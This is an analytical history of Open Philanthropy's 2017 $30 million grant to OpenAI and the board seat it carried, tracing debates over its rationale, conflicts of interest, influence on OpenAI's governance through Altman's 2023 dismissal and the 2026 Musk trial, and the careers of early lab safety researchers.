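Open Philanthropy began its published argument by claiming that a few industrial labs would matter a great deal to AI safety. It wanted to get close to organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought such labs would probably be essential to good safety research, especially if industry pulled further ahead of the universities. It also thought that their interest would make the subject more respectable, and that they would help shape the policy debate if transformative AI seemed close.

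Karnofsky explained the point about respectability at a public event in San Francisco in June 2017 (transcript in GiveWell 2017). He said that senior researchers have their own interests and seldom change subject, and that junior researchers are reluctant to enter a field where they see no senior people because they doubt it offers a career. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Open Philanthropy knew how to work on it in universities, through grants to professors and a planned fellowship for students. But many of the best people and most prestigious jobs were in industry, where, he said, "we just had no idea how to make a difference".

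Relying largely on its technical advisers' views, Open Philanthropy judged that only OpenAI and DeepMind fitted its description well. Vicarious, whose founders had been at the Puerto Rico conference, might have fitted too, but it published too little for anyone to be confident. Karnofsky pointed out that a foundation can't make a grant to Google Brain, and the same applied to DeepMind, which Google also owned. As a non-profit, OpenAI was the only one of the two that could accept a grant.

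Some readers at the time thought the list was too short. A commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical blog post of April 2017, argued that any definition that includes OpenAI must also include Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory, and probably Microsoft and Baidu. Facebook's laboratory said on its website that it wanted to develop systems with human-level intelligence. Google Brain is the odder omission, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published nine months before the grant, had three Google Brain researchers among its six authors. If six labs had a fair chance of building transformative AI, a board seat at one of them gave less influence over the outcome than Open Philanthropy's argument implied. Open Philanthropy still had a practical reason to choose OpenAI, since none of the other five could have accepted a grant in exchange for a board seat.

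Open Philanthropy thought it could contribute to OpenAI because it believed OpenAI's leaders shared its values, including its concern about the risks of advanced AI, but had started from different assumptions. It had disagreed with OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secret. By 2017, OpenAI had published statements closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Both organisations were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew one another, which would make it easier to talk.

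This argument is slightly awkward, because a director who agrees with everyone else on a board doesn't change its decisions. Karnofsky gave a better version in June, when he said that OpenAI's founders had good intentions and wanted to do as much as they could for safety, but that Open Philanthropy was perhaps "more deeply entrenched in the safety community than they are". On this account, he was offering contacts and knowledge that the founders wanted but lacked. The partnership didn't cause OpenAI's shift on openness, at least, since Ilya Sutskever and Musk had agreed on it in January 2016.

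Open Philanthropy would have gained some of the expected benefits even if OpenAI had never changed. Its staff would understand AI research better, get to know leading researchers and become better at choosing other grants. These benefits were much safer to predict than influence over OpenAI. They are reasonable for a funder to pay for, but $30 million is a lot to pay for them alone.

### Why $30 million

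The $30 million grant to OpenAI was nearly a third of what donors had given at Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2016, which was a little over $100 million, not counting GiveWell's top charities. Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing". Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which borrows from venture capital. A funder makes ten grants and accepts that nine may achieve nothing, provided the tenth does enough good to make up for the rest.

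Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly in case transformative AI arrived early. It thought AI risk would matter disproportionately if this happened within 20 years, since there would be little time to prepare. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. If transformative AI took 60 years, OpenAI might no longer exist by then, and the grant would have achieved very little.

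Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that transformative AI arrives early, and that a seat on OpenAI's board is useful only if it does. To match a grant that is equally useful either way, the seat would have to do ten times as much good in the early case. Open Philanthropy was in effect claiming that it would. Its argument therefore holds only if early arrival is reasonably likely, OpenAI is a leader when it happens, and a board seat gives real influence at that point.

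OpenAI did become a leader. By the time it won its court case against Musk in May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put its value at $852 billion. Few people would have predicted that in 2017, when OpenAI was small and depended on donations, so Open Philanthropy deserves credit for its judgement. Its prediction that the board seat would give it influence over OpenAI needs separate evidence.

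Open Philanthropy also made the grant because it found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and a close relationship with a leading lab would help it react to whatever happened. A grant for one line of research is useful only if that line turns out to be the right one. This is a fair argument for having a board seat, but it less clearly justifies paying $30 million for one.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant. That may be true of any large decision based on conversations with many people, but it meant that outsiders could not check the whole argument.

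### How much of OpenAI's money it was

OpenAI never received the $1 billion that its founders had said they and other donors would commit, although people in 2017 often compared the grant with that figure, of which it was 3%. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". By OpenAI's count, Musk ended up giving less than $45 million, while its other donors together gave more than $90 million.

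Musk has since testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent for its offices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI gives the same total, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Altman said he had contributed $3.75 million.

OpenAI did not say whether the "more than $90 million" from other donors included Open Philanthropy's $30 million, but its tax filings show that it did. The non-profit received about $130.5 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, or about $92.5 million without Musk's $38 million, which matches "more than $90 million". If the grant were on top of that figure, the total would have to be at least $158 million, but the non-profit reported only about $138 million in donations up to the end of 2023.

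Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 23% of the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2019, and nearly a third of those from donors other than Musk. Its share was higher in some years. The table assumes that OpenAI received one $10 million instalment in each calendar year, which the terms suggest but the summary filings don't confirm.

| Year | Donations to OpenAI ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's instalment ($ million) | Share |
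|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 10 | 30% |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 10 | 20% |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 10 | 30% |
| Total | 130.5 | 30 | 23% |

The first instalment was nearly as large as OpenAI's entire 2016 spending of $11.2 million. Open Philanthropy wrote in March 2017 that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue and that it was comfortable with the proportion it was providing. OpenAI did have other sources, but one of them was Musk, who could stop giving whenever he chose. In late 2017 he withheld his funding while the founders argued about who would control a planned for-profit company, so Open Philanthropy's money came at a useful time. By OpenAI's account, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs.

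The grant made up a large share of OpenAI's budget, which made Karnofsky the representative of a major backer when he joined the board. It may not have sped OpenAI up much, because other donors or investors might have provided the money instead.

### The tests for renewal

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups, and how closely the two organisations agreed about AI risk.

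The decision to renew would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of advanced AI, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. Because of the "and/or", the grant could meet this test even if OpenAI was doing harm, so long as Karnofsky was making it somewhat better. That made the test hard to fail, and Karnofsky would be among the people best placed to judge whether his own work had helped. There is a case for such a test, since a board seat at a dangerous lab may be more valuable than one at a careful lab.

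At the June event, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's usual procedure for setting more exact tests. The person proposing a grant writes down measurable predictions and gives each a probability, so that somebody can score them a few years later. For an animal welfare campaign, the prediction might be an 80% chance that at least one company makes a major pledge within two years. For AI safety, he suggested counting the people working on it and the good papers, and asking trusted advisers how good the people and the research were.

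The published plans for OpenAI contain no numerical targets such as a safety team of ten by 2020, though Open Philanthropy may have written some privately. A public target would have let outsiders judge the grant without knowing what happened in board meetings, which directors usually can't discuss. It would also have given Karnofsky something definite to ask for.

### Advisers and housemates

At the end of its write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication.

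These ties had practical effects. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs that mattered, and at least two of those advisers received a salary from one of the labs. Karnofsky also proposed using advisers' opinions to help measure progress in the field. He and Tuna gave final approval to Open Philanthropy's grants, so unless he stepped aside on this one, he helped approve money for the employer of two housemates and a board seat for himself.

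In June, an audience member worried that OpenAI was making AI more powerful and not just safer. Karnofsky mentioned a new paper as evidence that OpenAI did safety work too. People watched pairs of short films of a simulated robot moving at random and picked the one that looked more like a back flip. The robot learned to do a back flip from these choices, without anyone writing a scoring rule for it. As Karnofsky had told the audience earlier that evening, the paper's main authors were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The paper was good, and OpenAI later trained InstructGPT by a similar method, but it was the work of his friends, some of whom had been doing safety research before the grant.

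In a comment on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Sarah Constantin wrote that from the outside the grant "looks like nepotism". Open Philanthropy had been slow to spend Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, and its largest grant was going to the employer of two of Karnofsky's friends when it could have gone to Stuart Russell. She accepted that people who work on the same problem get to know one another, and that friendship may reasonably suggest whom to consider, but thought an impersonal standard should then decide. GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy had grown, compared charities and recommended the most effective. Open Philanthropy's write-up did not compare OpenAI with other organisations or researchers working on safety. It argued that OpenAI was the lab Open Philanthropy could best influence, but outsiders could not observe that influence.

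Karnofsky answered that before making the grant, Open Philanthropy had talked extensively with FHI, MIRI and other people who were especially worried about labs like OpenAI, and had laid out the arguments on both sides. He added that this did not make the decision "automatically right", and he did not say what the people consulted had advised. FHI and MIRI were useful to consult because both had reason to object to a large grant to a lab that advanced AI. But Open Philanthropy also funded them, so they may not have been entirely frank.

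The ties don't show that the grant was a favour. Open Philanthropy had strong reasons to want a relationship with a lab, and OpenAI was the only leading lab that could accept its money. Amodei and Christiano already had jobs there. Friendship also helped make the partnership possible, and Open Philanthropy listed the existing relationships among its advantages. To reassure sceptics, Open Philanthropy could have asked someone with no friends at OpenAI to judge the case, but it did not describe doing so.

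### The price of the seat

Some people thought the board seat was a bargain at 3% of the money promised to OpenAI, but the blogger Benjamin Hoffman disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if $30 million was a trivial sum to OpenAI, it must be getting something else in return, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI's claim to be working on safety.

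In reply to Hoffman's post, a blogger who writes as Aceso Under Glass, and who disclosed her friendship with someone closely linked to both organisations, asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed the support. She noted that it had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. She suggested that it might have given Karnofsky a board seat for free, and charged for it only so that it could more easily refuse others. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, and added that the seat would also take up Karnofsky's time. Another commenter said that OpenAI's billion dollars had been pledged but was not necessarily in the bank, so $30 million might matter a good deal to it.

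The tax filings support the last commenter's view. OpenAI received a substantial sum, so it need not have sold the board seat for approval. But Hoffman had already argued that if the money was significant, Open Philanthropy was doing something worse, because it was helping to scale up an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous. His first objection depends on the grant being small and his second on its being large, so they can't both hold at full strength. The filings weaken the first but not the second, whose force depends on how much OpenAI would have raised without the grant and on whether its research was harmful at all.

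### The endorsement and the comparison with MIRI

Hoffman's worry about endorsement would hold even if the sum were large. He imagined a donor who did not already know the field and who saw, a year later, that Open Philanthropy, the funder whose judgement many effective altruists trusted, had paid OpenAI out of its AI safety budget. The donor would take this as a recommendation. If MIRI and the other institutes, which took money from the same funder, said nothing against OpenAI, the donor would take their silence as agreement.

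Open Philanthropy wanted OpenAI to lend credibility to safety research, rather than the reverse. A machine-learning student who ignored MIRI might listen to a lab that was making progress on machine learning. Jeffrey Ladish made this argument well in a comment on Hoffman's earlier post, saying that MIRI and FHI couldn't produce anything as credible to AI researchers as real advances in AI. Probably both happened, since a lab that employs safety researchers makes their subject look more serious and itself look more responsible.

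The comparison with MIRI caused the most resentment. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, one-sixtieth of its grant to OpenAI. Hoffman calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than the grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's new centre at Berkeley, put together. He suggested that its size was partly meant to put the other safety organisations in their place. Aceso Under Glass replied that supporting one organisation does not imply contempt for another, but understood the resentment, because MIRI's supporters had worried about AI when it was embarrassing to do so, and now the money was going to more respectable people who had dismissed the problem three years before.

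One explanation for most of the difference in funding between OpenAI and the institutes MIRI and FHI is that Open Philanthropy disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, which it said was a problem with its other grantees in the field. MIRI and FHI were so small that $10 million a year would have made either of them almost wholly dependent on a single funder, while OpenAI was big enough to take the money. Open Philanthropy's advisers also doubted MIRI's approach. Still, limiting grants in this way favours larger organisations, and a lab that builds AI will nearly always be larger than an institute concerned with its risks.

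Constantin thought that making a very powerful AI safe would require new fields of mathematics or computer science, while Christiano was working on the more modest problem of controlling systems built by known methods. Her more substantial fear about the endorsement was that if the biggest institution in the field did only that work, newcomers would conclude that it was the whole problem, and would like this conclusion because it let them work on safety without leaving an ordinary career in machine learning. Christiano replied that people should try the easier approaches thoroughly before rallying everyone behind a very hard one. He thought his own approach had about an even chance of working, and that MIRI's researchers would say it obviously couldn't.

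### Whether safety research and AI progress are in a race

The deepest disagreement was about the effect of adding another strong AI lab. Hoffman thought that OpenAI made a dangerous race with DeepMind more likely. Christiano, speaking only for himself, agreed that more groups are harder to coordinate, but thought that a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer might improve matters. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed Google was likely to do something destructive, would really decide that another lab could only make things worse and leave AI development to Google. For Christiano, the question was whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than its rivals.

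Karnofsky rejected the idea that safety research was in a race with research that makes AI more capable. He thought safety research would become easier as powerful AI got closer, because researchers could study systems more like it. In his view, much of the value of doing safety research in 2017 came from building a community of people used to thinking about the problem, and he doubted that ten years of pure safety research before any progress in AI would be worth much. If he was right, having friends inside a leading lab mattered more than slowing the lab down.

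Karnofsky's argument is strongest for problems that only appear in capable systems, and it fits the history of methods like learning from human feedback, which became useful once there were good language models to train. But it assumes that people will have time to use what they learn. Faster progress gives researchers better systems to study but less time to study them, and he did not say how he weighed the two. Someone who agreed with MIRI that the hard part is mathematical and takes decades would weigh them quite differently.

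In April 2017, the month after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, Christiano agreed with Hoffman that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment".

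## What the OpenAI board seat achieved, 2017 to 2023

The clearest public evidence of Holden Karnofsky disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders comes from his first year on the board. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Elon Musk's go-between with the lab, emailed Musk about a talk with Sam Altman. The founders had spent the summer planning a for-profit company. She wrote that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan and had "potentially offered" a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, though he hadn't firmly committed. Altman mentioned $100 million as a possible figure.

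This account is second-hand. Zilis was reporting what Altman said about Karnofsky, and the $100 million figure came from Altman, who had a reason to make the offer sound large. Two days earlier Musk had told the others that he would no longer fund OpenAI unless they committed to it, and Altman was trying to show that a non-profit could find money elsewhere. If the account is right, Karnofsky was using Open Philanthropy's money to influence how OpenAI was set up, which is the sort of influence a funder buys a board seat to get.

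Karnofsky didn't stop the plan. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), the talks failed because the other founders refused to give Musk full control. On 20 September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms would let him become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough. The exchange also went to Altman and two of Musk's aides, but not to Karnofsky, who was one of five directors.

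The extra money never arrived either. OpenAI's tax filings rule out another gift of $100 million. OpenAI received only about $7.5 million in donations from 2020 to the end of 2023, so Open Philanthropy can't have renewed the grant at its old size.

Musk thought little of the donors. In Brockman's notes of a conversation that November, Musk complains that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally". He must mean Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. Karnofsky had planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, but Musk evidently didn't think that made up for Moskovitz's absence.

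### The Charter and the capped-profit company

Musk left the board in February 2018. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had told the staff he would not work on safety, because the most important thing was catching up with Google. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that he called this reckless in front of everyone and that Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Both witnesses have large stakes in OpenAI and were helping its defence. Still, the trophy suggests that some staff cared about safety and were willing to argue for it without the board's help.

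Musk's exit left about four directors, so Karnofsky's vote counted for more than it ever would again. He was the only director who was neither a founder nor an employee. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

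Karnofsky would have liked all of this, because it matches what Open Philanthropy had wanted a lab to believe and addresses the fear that a second strong lab would only produce a race. But nobody at OpenAI or Open Philanthropy has said publicly which clauses he argued for, if any. The two organisations already had no clear disagreement by the time of the grant, which may have been why Karnofsky joined. If so, the Charter would have looked much the same without him.

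There is equally little evidence about the next big decision. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than 33 times Open Philanthropy's whole grant.

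Karnofsky was a director throughout, but how he voted is not public. The cap and the voting rule look like concessions to someone who disliked the for-profit plan. That may well have been Karnofsky, but it could also have been Sutskever, who had told Musk in a September 2017 call that he preferred a new entity "beholden to the mission" to an ordinary company attached to a non-profit. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the arrangement because it seemed designed to resist investors.

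The new company also made it more important for directors to be independent, and Karnofsky was not fully independent. He was one of the two directors whom the grant had made responsible for overseeing safety, and in 2017 he had married Daniela Amodei, who later became OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. The marriage would have helped him find out what was going on, but it would also have made it awkward for him to tell the board that the safety work was poor.

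### How Helen Toner got the seat

By 2021 Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, a competitor, and Karnofsky gave the potential conflict of interest as his reason for leaving the board. Helen Toner replaced him. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank set up with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

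Karnofsky proposed Helen Toner for the board seat. She told Madhumita Murgia, for the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, that he was looking for a replacement and invited her to join. They had worked together at GiveWell, and she had later advised on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, mentioning her work at Open Philanthropy but not Karnofsky's part in choosing her. Altman praised her emphasis on safety.

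The 2017 terms had given the seat to Karnofsky by name, and the three years of funding were over. OpenAI's board had no known obligation to accept his choice of Toner. Its acceptance suggests that he had kept its trust, or that a thoughtful policy expert seemed harmless. Toner suspects the second, and told Murgia that the board had been looking for someone agreeable who wouldn't "rock the boat too much". Before accepting, she had asked whether the board had any real power to hold the company to account, and people close to it assured her that it did.

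The board had nine members when she arrived, and she compared it to the board of a young start-up, where directors help out and do what the chief executive thinks is right. Karnofsky had just spent four years on the same board. He may have acted differently, but a director who wanted OpenAI to hire more safety researchers would have had to push against that habit of deference.

### The dismissal of Altman

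Three outside directors left the board in 2023: the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Zilis. Of the six members who remained, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Toner, McCauley and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, did not. On 17 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Their four votes would have been one short of a majority on the nine-member board that Toner had joined.

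Employees and investors revolted, and Sutskever changed sides. Within five days Altman was chief executive again and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat.

Many people attributed Altman's dismissal to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley both had links to the movement, whose most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted of fraud earlier that month. Toner had also just co-written a paper that criticised the launch of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic's caution, and Altman had complained to her about it. Anthropic's president was married to the man who had picked Toner for the board, which made it easy to portray her as friendly to a rival. Critics also called her a "decel", someone who wants to hold technology back.

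Toner denied this as soon as she left, saying that the board was "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). She later said in a podcast interview that the problem was trust (Fortune, 2024). She said that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for whatever worried the directors, and that they had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She also accused him of misleading the board about the company's safety processes and of not telling it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She said that conversations with senior executives that autumn led the directors to consider acting.

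### What the 2026 trial added

Several of these people testified in Musk's lawsuit. Toner repeated that directors had found out about ChatGPT through social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had also come to doubt that the non-profit's board was really overseeing the company, when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

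This testimony is harder to discount because it did not come only from those two. Sutskever, who came from Google and whose position did not depend on the grant, had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, Bloomberg Government reports. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his testimony that he spent months gathering evidence. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and Zilis recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors.

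These witnesses aren't neutral either. Murati now runs a competing start-up, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati had also wanted Altman to stay, because she feared OpenAI would collapse without him. But their interests differ, and none of them got to OpenAI through Open Philanthropy, so the complaints can't just reflect an effective altruist's view of the company.

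Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". An outside law firm had concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner objected that the firm had addressed whether the board had to dismiss him, when the board had been asking whether it could trust him.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Musk said he would appeal.

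The seat's history is fairly discouraging for funders who hope to influence a lab through its board. Toner, the second person to hold the seat, helped to use a director's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and lost her own place as a result. The board had enough votes to dismiss him but could not keep him out once, by the new chairman's count, more than 95% of employees had asked for him back. The directors had expected to be told about important launches but weren't, and they also had little chance to build support before the dismissal. Toner concluded that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves and that pressure has to come from outside. Some people in effective altruism think the board handled the dismissal badly and wasted the community's most valuable position at any lab. They may be right, but the seat would not have been worth much either if keeping it had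 meant never using its powers.

### Did the grant speed OpenAI up?

Karnofsky's influence has to be weighed against the possibility that the $30 million helped OpenAI advance faster and left less time to make AI safe. People in effective altruism have argued about this at length. The most detailed defence of the funding came in an online discussion, from a former director of the AI company Vicarious who wrote as part of the funder's side after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky.

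This defender put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without Open Philanthropy at effectively zero. That is clearly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. The defender also argued that without the grant OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. Other early donors might have given more too. On this view the grant did not speed OpenAI up, and the defender hoped it had slowed the lab down.

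A critic asked why OpenAI would give away a board seat if it had other, equally good ways to raise the money. The defender replied that young companies routinely give seats to major backers, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to an invitation than a sale. Another critic thought the defender was treating research as too predictable. If an expensive experiment fails, a lab may have to abandon the approach unless it has money left to adjust the experiment and try again.

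The second critic compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular result. OpenAI received about $100 million from other donors up to 2019, which would buy 100 draws and a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The grant's extra $30 million raises that to 73%. If OpenAI already had Microsoft's billion, success would be almost certain and the grant would add almost nothing. These odds are invented, but they show why the two sides disagree, because the grant matters more the harder the money was to replace.

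The defender replied that investors don't wait for a spectacular result. Vicarious had raised several rounds on a good story and smaller milestones. Start-ups generally do get funded this way, and OpenAI's founders had better reputations than most.

The defender's suggestion that OpenAI could, in theory, have drawn on the $1 billion its backers had pledged is weaker, since most of that money never came. But Brockman wrote in November 2017, while drafting what to tell Musk, that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money "wouldn't make us move faster" at that point. He may have been trying to sound more confident than he was. He also concluded in his notes, though, that he and Sutskever "truly want" a for-profit company, so if donations had stopped, they would probably have gone to investors earlier, as the defender supposed.

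Karnofsky has since defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else being equal, but thought it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had done net harm. He said much of the point of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

The money may have mattered less than the people who followed it. One participant in a similar discussion guessed that staff who shared effective altruism's concerns had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI, and that the money's effect was trivial by comparison. The same person didn't think the grant was responsible for most of those people being there. No one has measured how many joined because Open Philanthropy's involvement made the lab look respectable, so the grant's effect on hiring is unknown.

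The grant probably sped OpenAI up a little in 2017 and 2018, when other money was least certain, and made little difference once Microsoft invested. Whether the grant was worthwhile depends on what the board seat achieved for safety.

### Safety staff, and what the directors can't say

OpenAI had a three-person safety team in mid-2017. Paul Christiano later led a team working on language model alignment, and Daniela Amodei's role put safety near the top of the company. Several leading safety staff then left and joined Anthropic. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, spread over four years. Zico Kolter, a director since 2024, said at the trial that about 200 people were working on safety.

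Some supporters of the grant took the Superalignment promise as proof that the grant had worked. Karnofsky had left the board nearly two years earlier, although Toner was still a director. The promise also covered only a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, which would be less than 0.1% of what the company would have in 2027 if its computing power grew 4.2-fold each year, as one sceptic assumed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another safety team, testified that her team and the Superalignment team were both closed in 2024. She had worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked their experience with safety.

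Nobody has publicly linked any of these hires or teams to Karnofsky or Toner. The grant's anonymous defender wrote only that Karnofsky had held "space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. These remarks are reason to think the seat had some effect, but we can't tell how much from them, because they come from the side that made the grant and nobody else can check them.

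Toner still owes OpenAI a legal duty of confidentiality too. The trial made some of the lab's private papers public, but the lawyers chose them as evidence of whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk, and Karnofsky's work on safety was not relevant to that question.

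## Researchers who came to the labs from FHI, MIRI and CHAI

The careers of the labs' early safety staff are public, unlike most of what OpenAI's directors said to one another. But these records can make the AI risk community look more influential than it was, because an institute can claim someone as one of its people after an internship, a workshop or an honorary title, and a list of those who moved to the labs leaves out everyone the labs hired from elsewhere.

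The table covers 13 people who worked on safety or policy at DeepMind or OpenAI, including some with no known tie to the community. It gives the closest tie each person had before the lab hired them.

| Person | Closest tie to the community | Who paid for it | Lab and year | Main work there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Employee of FHI for six months | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | DeepMind, 2016 | Safety |
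| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student at CHAI | CHAI's donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy | DeepMind, by 2021 | Safety |
| Miles Brundage | Employee of FHI | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | OpenAI, 2018 | Policy |
| Allan Dafoe | Associate of FHI, later head of its AI governance centre | Yale, then FHI's donors | DeepMind, 2021 | Governance |
| Girish Sastry | Co-wrote a safety paper with FHI's Owain Evans | Not known | OpenAI, by 2019 | Policy |
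| Victoria Krakovna | Co-founder of FLI | Nobody (volunteer) | DeepMind, 2016 | Safety |
| Paul Christiano | FLI grant; guest at MIRI workshops | FLI | OpenAI, 2017 | Safety |
| Ramana Kumar | FLI grant; co-wrote a paper with a MIRI researcher | FLI | DeepMind, by 2020 | Safety |
| Dario Amodei | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2016 | Safety |
| Laurent Orseau | None known | – | DeepMind, 2014 | Safety and AI theory |
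| Pedro Ortega | None known | – | DeepMind, 2016 | Safety |
| Tom Brown | None known | – | OpenAI, 2017 | Engineering, including safety experiments |
| Joshua Achiam | None known | – | OpenAI, 2017 | Safety |

Brundage, Dafoe and Sastry went into policy or governance rather than safety teams in the sense used here. Of the other ten, only Leike and Shah had worked or studied at one of the three institutes. Four more had looser ties, and the biographies of the remaining four mention none. Ortega had a machine-learning doctorate from Cambridge. Brown had been chief technology officer of Grouper, a start-up that arranged meetings between strangers, according to Tang, Clark and Brockman in *Team update*, OpenAI's notice welcoming him and Christiano. Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017 and took a full-time job in safety research there that December, according to trial coverage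 reposted by TechYes.

The table is incomplete. Institutes often announce where their alumni go, so people with ties to them are easier to find, and a complete list would probably contain more people without such ties, like Ortega.

Krakovna never worked for any of the three institutes, but she credits the "rationality community", the circle around LessWrong, with drawing her into AI safety. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalls that she got involved in the community while she was a doctoral student in statistics. It convinced her that AI safety was important, which led her to help found FLI. She met AI researchers at FLI's events, and this pushed her thesis towards machine learning. She stayed on FLI's board after joining DeepMind.

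### FHI's six-month fellow

Jan Leike is the clearest example of a researcher whom the community's money supported before he joined a lab. Musk and Open Philanthropy funded FLI's largest 2015 grant, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute hired Leike as the centre's machine-learning fellow and Miles Brundage as its policy fellow. Leike stayed for about six months, then joined DeepMind's safety group late that year, at about the same time as Krakovna and Ortega. Business Insider reported the three appointments but could not find out when DeepMind had formed the group.

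Leike might well have reached DeepMind without FHI, because he already had connections there. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who had earlier supervised the doctorate of DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg. While still a student, Leike wrote a paper with Hutter, DeepMind safety researcher Laurent Orseau and one other researcher. The paper won a prize at a leading AI conference in June 2016.

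FHI may have done more to change what he worked on. His doctorate was on the mathematical theory of learning machines. At FHI he joined a project with OpenAI and DeepMind on what a system should do when its reward signal becomes sparse or disappears because nobody is checking its work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this problem scalable oversight, and a few months later he was working with colleagues at both labs on a paper about a solution.

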